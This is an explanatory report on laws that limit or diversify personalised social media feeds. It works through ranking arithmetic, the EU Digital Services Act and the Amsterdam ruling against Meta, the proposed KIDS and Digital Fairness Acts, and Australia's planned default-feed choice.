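# Regulating recommender systems: laws that limit personalised feeds or require diverse ones, and whether they work

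## How feeds are ranked and what a law can change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a social network, a video or music service, or an online shop. Most large platforms personalise the order, using predictions made from data about each user. The European Union and China require platforms to let users turn personalisation off. Several US states restrict personalised feeds for minors, Australia has taken up the idea of making users choose their feed, and German media law deals with the variety of what platforms show. Researchers have altered people's feeds in similar ways and measured the results.

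What such a law can achieve depends on where in the ranking process it intervenes.

### From candidate posts to a finished feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four stages in building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then generates candidates by narrowing what may be billions of items to a pool small enough to examine closely. Next, it ranks the candidates by a score meant to capture the value of showing each one to that user at that moment. Finally, it re-ranks them for secondary reasons, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

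Facebook's main feed follows this pattern closely. According to the June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the system collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model picks out about 500 of them. Heavier models then predict how the user will react to each one, and the system sorts them by a relevance score. X's "For You" feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and also on posts from strangers, which a similarity search finds across the whole platform.

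The predictions concern engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. In the code that X released in May 2026, a model estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions for each post, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

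Ranking formulas give positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The inputs are personal, and Facebook's include how often a user has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past 7 days and how many videos the user has watched for more than 30 seconds in the past 14 days. EU data protection law calls this profiling, which it defines as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests or behaviour.

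Platforms have goals besides engagement, including keeping users content for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that engagement still dominates because no one has a good way to connect a single ranking decision to a long-term goal, while every post in a feed produces immediate feedback about whether the user reacted to it.

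Suppose the candidate stage has produced five posts for one user, and the feed has three places. Three of the posts are about football, with predicted engagement scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. A news report scores 0.60 and a friend's photo 0.50. (The scale is arbitrary. Actual engagement rates are below 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.) Ranking by predicted engagement fills the feed with the three football posts, for a total score of 2.55.

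The ranking stage cannot detect the repetition, because X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates. The third football post scores 0.80 whether or not the user has just seen two others. Any correction for repetition therefore has to come afterwards, in re-ranking. If the platform caps each topic at two posts, the news report replaces the lowest-scoring football post and the total score falls to 2.35.

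The platform has lost 0.20 by this calculation, but it may have lost nothing in practice, because the calculation assumes that users value a third football item as much as the first. Most recommender systems diversify to some extent, meaning they change the ranking so that the items differ more from one another or from what the user usually sees. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) collects the platforms' stated reasons. Instagram wants to avoid monotony, Spotify wants to help listeners find new music, and TikTok wants to avoid showing clusters of videos about, for example, extreme dieting that would be harmless one at a time. Platforms also have a statistical reason to diversify, because their predictions are poor and a mixed feed depends less on any one of them being right.

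How varied a feed is depends partly on what the platform counts as repetition. X lowers the scores of repeated authors, which would not affect three football posts from different accounts. Facebook tries to mix formats, but a video, a photo and a link about football would satisfy that aim. Meta (2020), describing Instagram, gave the example of basketball videos from several authors in one session. It called variety of subject the hardest kind to maintain because the system first has to work out what each post is about.

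### Trading relevance against repetition

A cap is a blunt tool. The classic graduated method comes from document search, where Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a criterion called maximal marginal relevance. It fills a list one place at a time. At each step it picks the item with the best balance between relevance and difference from the items already chosen. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a paper on search results that feed language models, writes the rule as

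$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in R \setminus S} \left[ \lambda \, \mathrm{Sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda) \max_{d_j \in S} \mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j) \right]$$

Here R is the set of candidates, S the set already chosen, and q the query. Carbonell and Goldstein allowed a user profile to replace the query, so the formula can be applied to feeds by using predicted engagement as the first similarity term. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the formula gives the plain relevance ranking, and at 0 it ranks candidates only by how much they differ from the items already chosen.

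Suppose λ is 0.7, and two posts have similarity 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. In the first round, each post scores 0.7 times its predicted engagement, with no penalty because no post has been chosen yet. From the second round on, each remaining football post loses 0.3.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.90 | **0.630** | in the feed | in the feed |
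| Football | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Football | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| News | 0.60 | 0.420 | **0.420** | in the feed |
| Friend's photo | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.350 | **0.350** |

The feed consists of the best football post, the news and the photo, with total predicted engagement of 2.00. This result depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0.75, a second football post beats the photo in the last round, which gives the same three posts as the cap and a total of 2.35. At λ = 0.9, the penalty is too small to affect the selection, and the feed is again the three football posts. A legal duty to "diversify" that let the platform choose λ could therefore change the feed substantially or not at all.

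Platforms use variants of this formula today. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that multiplies a notification's score by a penalty factor when it resembles recent ones in author, content or type. Meta reported fewer notifications and a higher click rate. Sending fewer notifications can raise the click rate by itself, so the result is only weak evidence that variety benefits the platform. The example does show a platform diversifying for commercial reasons, without a law requiring it.

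Two limits apply to all such methods. First, as Bengani and colleagues point out, re-ranking can only rearrange what the candidate stage has supplied. If that stage had gathered five football posts, no value of λ would have produced a news report. Second, a feed with varied content may not offer a balance of opinion. *Factual Yet One-Sided* notes that documents on the same side of a dispute can use different arguments and wording, and so count as dissimilar. How to measure political or news diversity is a separate problem, which arises directly in German media law.

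### Switching off personalisation is a different operation

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the user follows. Facebook offers one under the label "Following". If the photo, the news report and the 0.80 football post in the example are the newest, the chronological feed shows those three, with total predicted engagement of 1.90. It covers three topics, like the feed that maximal marginal relevance produced, but only because those posts happen to be the newest. On the evening of a big match, the three football posts might well be the newest, and a user who had switched personalisation off would see only football. A personalised feed capped at two posts per topic would be more varied.

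Popularity ranking, which orders items by how many people engage with them, has the same weakness. Every user in a region gets the same ranking, so where football is the favourite subject, people who would rather have the news will get football. Exposure diversity, the variety of content a person is shown, can also move in opposite directions for individuals and for the public as a whole. Bengani and colleagues report that when Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations, the diversity of each listener's streams fell by 11.5 percent while diversity across all listeners rose by almost 6 percent. Removing personalisation there might have broadened each person's listening but made different people's listening more alike.

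Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky that tested the two operations separately. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extremely active and toxic accounts. The engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The third feed also had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than engagement-feed users did. It was "diversified" only in the sense that it shifted attention away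 from a few loud accounts; the researchers did not set out to mix topics.

### Three different complaints

The worry that personalisation narrows what people see is older than most of today's feeds. Wink's reading notes on Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* list its forerunners, including Nicholas Negroponte's 1994 vision of a "Daily Me" and Cass Sunstein's writing on personalised media. Pariser dated the start of the era of personalisation to 4 December 2009, when Google announced personalised search. His best-known example, repeated in Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*, was a search for "Egypt" that gave some people news of the 2011 revolution and others only holiday offers. In his account, each person is alone in their filter bubble, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it.

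The supposed mechanism is a feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes its general form, in which users react to what the system shows them, their reactions become training data, and the updated model shows them more of the same. The user with three football posts can click only on football, so the system may score football posts even higher tomorrow. The loop's existence does not show how much it narrows anyone's view, and the evidence on how like-minded feeds are, much of it from Facebook, is mixed.

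Many of the new laws have other aims. Some are meant to reduce compulsive use, particularly by children, which a more varied feed won't necessarily do. A skilful mix of football, news and photos might keep a teenager scrolling longer than football alone. Other laws are meant to give users control. A person who understands the alternatives and picks the 2.55 football feed has exercised full control, even though the feed hasn't changed. The same rule can therefore succeed by one standard and fail by another, and people who disagree about whether these laws work are often using different standards.

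### Four kinds of rule

The mildest rule requires a platform to offer an alternative feed. The leading example is Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms and search engines must always provide one option not based on profiling (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). The default, meaning the feed a user gets without choosing one, can stay the same. In the example, users keep seeing the three football posts unless they find the setting and change it.

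A second approach makes the user choose. The platform must ask and may not treat silence as an answer, so the result depends heavily on how the options are worded and ordered. Lawmakers can also ban personalisation for a group, in practice minors. A fifteen-year-old then gets a chronological feed without doing anything, provided the platform knows the user's age.

Unlike all of these, rules that require variety leave personalisation running and act on the re-ranking stage. The platform may still put the 0.90 football post at the top, but it must vary the posts that follow. These rules need the most judgement from the state, because someone has to decide which differences count as variety.

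Different kinds of law draw different objections. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that too much such regulation invites government control over the flow of information. That concern applies more to laws that require varied content than to laws that require an extra feed option. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* argues that the choice between today's default feeds and a chronological one is a false one, because platforms could build personalised feeds that serve users' long-term interests. Its expert group wants such feeds to be the default for minors, with a non-personalised feed used when the platform knows too little about what benefits them.

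### How much a rule can achieve

The size of a rule's effect depends on how many people's feeds change and stay changed, how much each feed changes, and how that change affects the outcome the lawmaker cares about.

It is easy to overestimate how many people will use an alternative feed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of audits under the Digital Services Act, reports that EY's auditors confirmed that Facebook's feed selector existed and was easy to reach. It also cites research showing that people must understand such an option and notice what it does. Even among volunteers, many drop out. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 17,095 people installed a browser extension that could re-rank their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, but only 9,386 both kept it for a week and completed at least one survey.

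A law may change each feed only slightly, or change the wrong thing. In the match-night example, switching to chronological order changes nothing. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that chronological ranking and added exposure to the other party alter much of a feed without targeting the posts that polarise people.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings over six months. Taken together, the rankings lowered affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing political side's supporters) by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so the direction of an effect can depend on the platform.

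The three quantities multiply. In a hypothetical case, a law requires platforms to offer the chronological feed from the example, and 4 percent of users switch to it and stay. Each of them sees two fewer football posts, and each post removed cuts a person's use by three minutes a day. The average reduction across all users is 0.04 × 2 × 3 = 0.24 minutes a day, or about 14 seconds. If the law instead made the chronological feed the default and 60 percent of users kept it, the average reduction would be 3.6 minutes. A compulsory cap of two posts per topic would remove only one football post, but from everyone's feed, so the average reduction would be 3 minutes.

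The arithmetic leaves out the effects users have on one another. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect on polarisation if a platform itself adopted them, partly because people would change what they post to suit the new ranking. People have little reason to do that for an option that 4 percent of users take up.

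## The European Union: a right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this duty. It designated Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as very large platforms in April 2023, and companies began to offer such options that summer.

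### What the Act requires and what it leaves open

Article 38 requires the second feed, and Article 27 sets the rules for switching between feeds. Article 27 also requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking in their terms and conditions. A platform with several ranking options must let users choose one and change it "at any time", using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. A mid-sized network with a single personalised feed does not have to add another.

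Article 25 covers interface design in general. It prohibits designs, commonly known as dark patterns, that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The Commission may issue guidelines on particular practices, including asking people again for a choice they have already made.

None of these provisions sets the default, so platforms can still start everyone on the personalised feed. Platforms also choose how to order posts in the alternative feed. They can rank posts by popularity or show posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The chronological option uses personal data, because it relies on the list of accounts a person follows, but it qualifies because the platform predicts nothing from that list. The Act also does not explicitly specify how long a user's choice must last. Until a Dutch court ruled on the question, it was unclear whether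 a platform could lawfully return someone to the personalised feed the day after they chose the chronological one.

### The alternatives that platforms built

TikTok's main feed consists largely of videos from accounts the user does not follow, so a feed of only followed accounts would have been a poor substitute. European users who switch off personalisation instead see videos that are popular where they live and around the world.

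Meta offered chronological feeds of followed accounts on Facebook and Instagram. In April 2025, the civil-society organisations Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, European Digital Rights and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte complained about these feeds to the Irish regulator on behalf of a user living in Ireland. *Complaint against Meta Platforms* reports that reaching the chronological feed took two clicks in Instagram's mobile app, three on Facebook's website and four in Facebook's app, where users had to open a menu and select "Feeds". No label explained that "Feeds" showed the newest posts first. The groups had examined the interface three times since February 2024. The only change they found between the last two checks, in July 2024 and March 2025, was that Meta had moved "Feeds" from the bottom of the menu page to the top.

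The groups' main complaint was that the personalised feed came back whenever the user restarted the app. They conceded that the Act does not explicitly require platforms to let users make a non-profiling feed their default, but argued that the wording of Article 27 implies this. To "select" something usually means to choose it once, they said, and a right to modify the selection at any time would be superfluous if the app discarded it at every restart. They added that if Article 25 treats repeated requests for the same choice as suspect, overriding the choice must be worse.

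The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because "at any time" could mean only that the switch must always be available, which Meta's was. The groups' stronger argument was based on the provision's purpose, since control that expires within hours is of little use to users.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, the Dutch member of that group, also sued Meta in Amsterdam. It used summary proceedings, a fast track for urgent cases, because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the organisation made four complaints about Facebook and Instagram. The non-profiling option was hard to reach. The platforms brought back the profiled feed at the start of each session and when the user moved between sections of the app. Users could not make their choice permanent. Users who switched got a noticeably different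 interface that lacked some essential functions.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta's Irish subsidiary was breaching Articles 27(3) and 38. Discussing the election, the court said that people's freedom to choose how a platform ranks information is fundamental to their freedom to gather information, which a democratic process needs. It also held that Meta could not treat moving from the home page to the video section as a decision to return to profiling. Users can make that move without the deliberate act needed to pick the non-profiling feed.

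The court held that making users choose again each time they opened the app was incompatible with the text of Article 27(3). It also found that the repetition caused choice fatigue, the tendency of people to stop exercising a choice they have to make repeatedly, and infringed users' autonomy, contrary to Article 25. Because the judges treated a choice that keeps disappearing as no real choice, they did not need an explicit rule that the choice must persist, which the Act lacks.

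The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice across all sections of the platforms and after the user closes and reopens them. Meta also had to make the option directly accessible on Instagram's Android home page, in Reels (Instagram's video section) and on the corresponding pages of Facebook. The judges cited the two platforms' comments sections, where users can change the order directly, as a model. They did not change the default, so a Dutch user who has never used the control still gets the personalised feed.

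The ruling was less favourable to Facebook's selector than EY's audit had been. An audit of whether a control exists and works can pass a design that doesn't save the user's choice, but the court considered whether people could keep the feed they wanted.

In its defence, Meta argued that any measures should lapse after the election, when the urgency would be over. It also said it could not comply within two weeks, because the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. If both arguments had been accepted, the order would have expired before Meta could comply. Fabbri notes that the company never addressed whether its controls were effective.

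The work took about three months. Meta obtained an extension to 31 December 2025 and introduced the new interface on 6 January 2026, six days late. About 4 percent of users could not see it until at least mid-March. Meta said it had temporarily kept them on the old version while it fixed bugs.

Meta appealed in January. One day before the hearing, it withdrew all its objections except the procedural ones, chiefly that the case had not been urgent enough for summary proceedings. On 10 March 2026, the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to 10 million euros. Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the substance. The Dutch interface stays in place in the meantime. If Meta wins, it may be able to give Dutch users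 the same version as the rest of the EU.

Meta has also argued that the matter belongs to the Commission and other European regulators, not national courts. Fabbri rejects this legal argument because private lawsuits are one way to enforce the Act. The argument has some practical merit, since the ruling left Facebook with one feed control in the Netherlands and another in the other member states, and a court elsewhere could read Article 27 differently. But the Commission could have prevented such differences by publishing its own interpretation of the provision, and Fabbri found that it had not.

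The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, has since issued *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). In the Board's view, platforms should present feed options equally, should not nudge people towards the one that uses profiling, and should honour the choice. This is close to the Amsterdam court's position. The Board went further on data, saying that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user while the non-profiling option is on. Under that reading, if a person used the chronological feed for six months and then switched back, the platform would have no new profiling data about them from that period.

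### YouTube's empty home page

YouTube's home page has no chronological feed to switch to. According to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), sent to the Belgian regulator in March, users can escape profiling only by turning off YouTube History, which means losing the record of videos they have watched. YouTube does not mention in its settings that a non-profiling recommender system exists. It labels the control as a way to "pause" the history and warns users that pausing may limit personalised features in other Google services.

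Users who turn off their viewing history see a blank home page with a permanent prompt to turn it back on. Recommendations still appear next to a video while it plays, and EDRi presumes that these do not rely on profiling. EDRi bases its legal argument on the phrase "for each of their recommender systems" in Article 38. It argues that the home page has its own recommender system and therefore needs its own alternative, which a blank page does not provide. EDRi suggested filling the page with popular or currently most-watched videos, separating the feed choice from the viewing history, and applying the choice to all of a user's devices.

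YouTube's empty home page is a poor way to give people control over their recommendations, because it makes them give up recommendations on that page altogether. Google could answer that a page without recommendations also involves no profiling. Some users might even prefer an empty page to a list of popular videos, for example if they want to spend less time on YouTube.

The two complaints report the following steps.

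| Service | Tested | Steps to the non-profiling option | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, mobile app | March 2025 | 2 | Personalised feed returns at restart |
| Facebook, website | March 2025 | 3 | Personalised feed returns at the next visit |
| Facebook, mobile app | March 2025 | 4 | Personalised feed returns at restart |
| YouTube, website | February 2026 | At least 5 | Home page is blank; two clicks restore profiling |
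| YouTube, Android app | February 2026 | 7 | Home page is blank; two clicks restore profiling |

How often a person must repeat the steps matters more than how many there are. Under Facebook's March 2025 design, someone who opened the app ten times a day and wanted the chronological feed each time would need 40 clicks a day, or 1,200 a month. YouTube's seven steps are needed only once. A rule that capped the number of clicks but ignored whether the choice was saved would have favoured Facebook.

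### How many people switch

The obvious way to judge Article 38 is by how many people use the option. Neither the complaint against Meta nor Fabbri's account of the lawsuit gives a figure. The organisations wrote only that people who already know about the alternative feeds are realistically a small minority, which is an inference from the design. This evidence cannot distinguish a take-up of 1 percent from one of 10 percent. In August 2025, two years after the first alternatives appeared, the Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a recommender system without profiling.

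Critics of opt-out rules nevertheless have a simple case. If only a few people use an option, it changes little for the public as a whole. Supporters reply that few people use it because platforms have made it hard to find and harder to keep. The two claims are easier to compare if take-up is split into parts:

$$\text{share of sessions without profiling} = K \times W \times R$$

K is the share of users who know the option exists and can find it. W is the share of those users who want it. R is the share of their sessions in which their choice is in force. With invented numbers, suppose that 20 percent know of the option and can find it, 30 percent of them want it, and the resets leave it in force in only one session out of three. Then 2 percent of all sessions are free of profiling. If the choice persists, R rises to 1 and the share of sessions free of profiling rises to 6 percent. If a visible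 control on the home page also raises K to 80 percent, that share rises to 24 percent.

In this example, better design multiplies use by twelve. But if only 5 percent of informed users want the option, the same improvements raise its share from about 0.3 percent to 4 percent, and the critics are still broadly right. Design determines K and R but not W, which limits how large the share can get. A compulsory prompt of the kind Australia has taken up would bring K close to 1 without changing that limit.

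The evidence supports the reply on K and R. The Amsterdam court found that the resets led to choice fatigue, and YouTube's menus do not mention the option. Both complaints also cite a 2022 Commission study on dark patterns, in which average users made inconsistent choices 47.24 percent of the time and vulnerable users 50.89 percent. Those figures suggest that manipulative design is a problem for average users as well as vulnerable ones. However, they do not directly measure how people use feeds, and without a comparison to neutral designs they cannot show how much of the inconsistency the design caused.

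W is harder to establish, partly because platforms influence it too. A user who tries the alternative and finds a blank page or missing functions may go back to the personalised feed without particularly liking profiling. According to the complaints, Meta and Google earn more from advertising when people stay longer, which gives both companies a reason to leave the alternative unattractive. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show how many people would choose a well-made alternative.

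The Dutch ruling makes it possible to test whether an easier control leads more people to choose a feed without profiling. Since January 2026, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have had a control that is easy to reach and saves their choice. The ruling gave users in neighbouring countries no right to one. Meta could compare Dutch take-up since the change with earlier Dutch take-up or with take-up in Belgium. The 4 percent of users who stayed on the old interface until March would also be a useful comparison group if Meta had picked them at random. A clear rise in Dutch take-up would support the case for the rule, and no rise would support its critics.

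Low use of the older designs is weak evidence of what people want. Someone who chose Facebook's chronological feed and found it gone the next morning would then have counted as a user of the personalised feed. Fabbri ends his account of the case by leaving open whether people will use more control once they have it.

A right can also be worth having when few people exercise it, since each person who switches gains control over how the platform uses their data for ranking. If the purpose is to reduce compulsive use or change public debate, the number of people who switch matters more, and so does the effect of a chronological feed on its readers. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X have tested that effect.

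### Duties that reach the default feed

The Act also imposes duties that cover a platform's whole service, so they can change the feed for all users, including those who never open their settings. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors, and to take measures against them. Article 35 lists adapting recommender systems among the possible measures.

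In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. Article 38, the opt-out rule, covers only the recommender system. A TikTok user can avoid profiling by switching to locally and globally popular videos, but Article 38 still allows autoplay and push notifications. The feed could therefore comply with Article 38 and still keep teenagers watching late at night.

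In July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta. Fabbri quotes its view that features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage users to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission was treating personalisation itself as a source of risk. Letting users switch off the personalised feed may not be enough to address that concern, since the people who scroll most compulsively are perhaps the least likely to do so.

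These duties reach further than the opt-out but are much less definite. Anyone can check whether YouTube's home page offers a non-profiling feed, but to show that a platform has done too little about compulsive use, the Commission has to establish that a design feature contributes to harm and that the platform's own assessment or countermeasures fell short. Platforms can contest each step, and they may respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. Fabbri suspects that the Commission prefers to wait to see how platforms redesign their services, because platforms could easily challenge any model feed it proposed on technical grounds.

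Article 28 also requires all but the smallest platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for those users. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what that involves. Its suggestions include adapting recommender systems so that minors see less harmful content, and turning off by default the features that contribute to excessive use. The guidelines are not binding, which is one reason the Commission has since proposed a new law.

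### What the KIDS Act would change

The European Commission presented the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* gives the full name as "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". News coverage focused on the rule that children under 15 could not open a social media account on their own. Dreyer objects in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that this rule is a very small part of a draft with more than 40 articles, which also contains a long list of binding design rules.

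Article 9 would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to use designs that aim at compulsive or excessive use by minors, or that will probably lead to it. Galissaire lists the draft's examples, which include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks and notifications meant to pull minors back. Recommender systems would also have to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. People give these signals unintentionally, for example by lingering on a video. Facebook's counts of fast scrolling and long viewing would be implicit signals, but a deliberate act such as following an account would not.

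A minor's feed could then remain personal, provided that it relied on what the minor had deliberately expressed. For the football fan from the earlier example, the system could still use the three clubs he follows, but not the fact that he watches every goal clip to the end. This measure is more selective than a chronological feed and harder to check from outside, because a regulator would need to inspect the inputs of the ranking models.

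The KIDS Act would also change the default for some adults, which under Article 38 has remained the personalised feed. Galissaire explains that the Act's design duties would apply unless the provider has established through an age check that the user is over 18. An adult who declined the check would therefore get the more restricted feed meant for minors.

### Consumer law: the Digital Fairness Act and the Dutch bill

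The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is consumer law and would protect adults as well. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The most visible change for users would be an off switch for addictive features, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. If personalised ranking counts as such a feature, as it did in the TikTok findings, the switch could give adults a second way to turn it off.

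It would also share the weakness of the first route, because an off switch helps only those who find it and use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, criticises the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* for leaving too much of the work to users. EDRi has spent years documenting what happens to switches that platforms don't want people to use. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That figure is for the whole proposal, which also covers matters such as subscriptions and influencer marketing, not for an off switch alone.

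The rules on interface design may do more to help people use existing feed options. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal repeats much of the wording of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. Article 25 covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already governs. The new rule could cover a streaming service that hid its personalisation settings. The Commission could extend a blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for certain large cross-border infringements.

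A separate article restricts advertising that targets minors based on profiling, but it does not cover the ranking of ordinary posts. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but also passages that need clarification or substantive improvement. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

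The Dutch member of parliament Barbara Kathmann, of the party PRO, has tried to move faster. Her bill of 2 November 2026 would class manipulative design as an unfair commercial practice, a category that Dutch consumer law already prohibits (Gore-Langton, *Banning the infinite scroll*, 2026). It would cover social media, games, dating apps and streaming services, and its targets include endless scrolling, autoplay and manipulative algorithms (Euronews, *Dutch MP proposes law banning 'harmful addictive design features'*, 2026).

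Hart van Nederland's *Wetsvoorstel van PRO moet eind maken aan verslavende sociale media* (2026) mentions two of the practices listed in the bill. One is removing every natural stopping point, which an endless feed does whether or not it uses profiling. The other is repeatedly presenting consumers with a question or choice they have already answered. YouTube's standing invitation to turn the history back on seems to be an example. Under the bill, Dutch users would no longer need a court to derive a ban on this from the general wording of Article 25.

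The bill's weak point is that the EU's Digital Fairness Act could displace the Dutch list soon after the Netherlands adopts it. The Commission wants to replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country has written into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. One stated aim is to stop countries from adding their own requirements, so the Dutch list would be at risk if the act passes in that form.

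## Australia: a required choice of default feed

Australia plans to make social media platforms ask users which feed they want to see first, whereas in Europe users who want a feed without profiling have to look for it. On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which obliges online services to reduce foreseeable harm and lets the communications minister introduce this requirement, which the government calls "My Feed, My Way". Platforms don't have to ask yet, because the minister still has to make the rules.

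### From Fix Our Feeds to the Act

The campaign behind the measure wanted a stricter rule than a required choice. In late 2025, as Australia prepared to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts, the advocacy group Teach Us Consent urged the government to "Fix our Feeds". Under its proposal, apps would open on recent posts from accounts the person follows, and personalised recommendations would stay off until the person asked for them. Supporters argued that ranking by engagement pushed misogynistic and violent material at young men in particular. Two former prime ministers from opposing parties, Malcolm Turnbull and Julia Gillard, backed the campaign, according to SBS's *Should adults opt in to switch off their social media algorithm*.

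The Australian Government was already working on a broader law, which a review of the Online Safety Act had recommended in 2024. It responded to the review in April 2026 and described its approach in May in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). On 8 September it released a draft bill and announced My Feed, My Way. The public had two weeks to comment.

*Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill passed the lower house in October with 23 amendments. The opposition, the conservative Coalition, was against it, so the Labor government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. In return, the Greens won larger fines, a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms, and an external complaints body. The Greens had also asked for a feed with recommendations off by default, but the reported terms did not include it. The Senate then approved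 the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

### What the law settles and what it leaves to the minister

My Feed, My Way does not appear in the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) concluded that My Feed, My Way rested on a general power of the minister. The draft required services to manage their design features appropriately and let the minister decide which services had to offer which "user empowerment tools". These tools let people manage how a design feature works for them, for example by controlling what kind of content the service recommends.

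The Act therefore creates the duty, the penalty and the power to make rules. The rules must set almost everything a user would notice, including the notification, the options and how long the choice lasts. A later minister could rewrite or drop the rules without amending the Act.

The draft put few conditions on that power. It required the minister to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's independent online safety regulator, before adding new categories of harmful material or exempting a service, but not before making rules on user empowerment tools. The Senate can still disallow ministerial rules.

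The communications department has opened a consultation on the feed rules. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) explains that the rules can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. The minister, Anika Wells, has announced a 12-month transition period for the wider duty of care. In the draft, that period ran from royal assent, the formal approval of an act, so the duty should apply from late 2027.

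### From the notification to a lasting choice

When they released the draft, Albanese and Wells said in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would notify both new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Including existing users matters a great deal, because asking only at sign-up would miss nearly everyone who already has an account.

Users choose between a default feed with personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The choice affects only which feed opens first, so someone who picks followed accounts could presumably still open a page of recommendations in another tab.

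As GeekRadar points out, the government's statement did not specify how a platform must order the posts from followed accounts, although Rintoul reported in *Social media laws* that they would be chronological. If the football fan from the earlier example follows 300 accounts, Instagram could show him all their recent posts in chronological order, or it could use his viewing history to pick the 30 he is most likely to react to. Both feeds would contain only posts from followed accounts, but the second would rely on profiling and so would not satisfy Article 38 in the EU.

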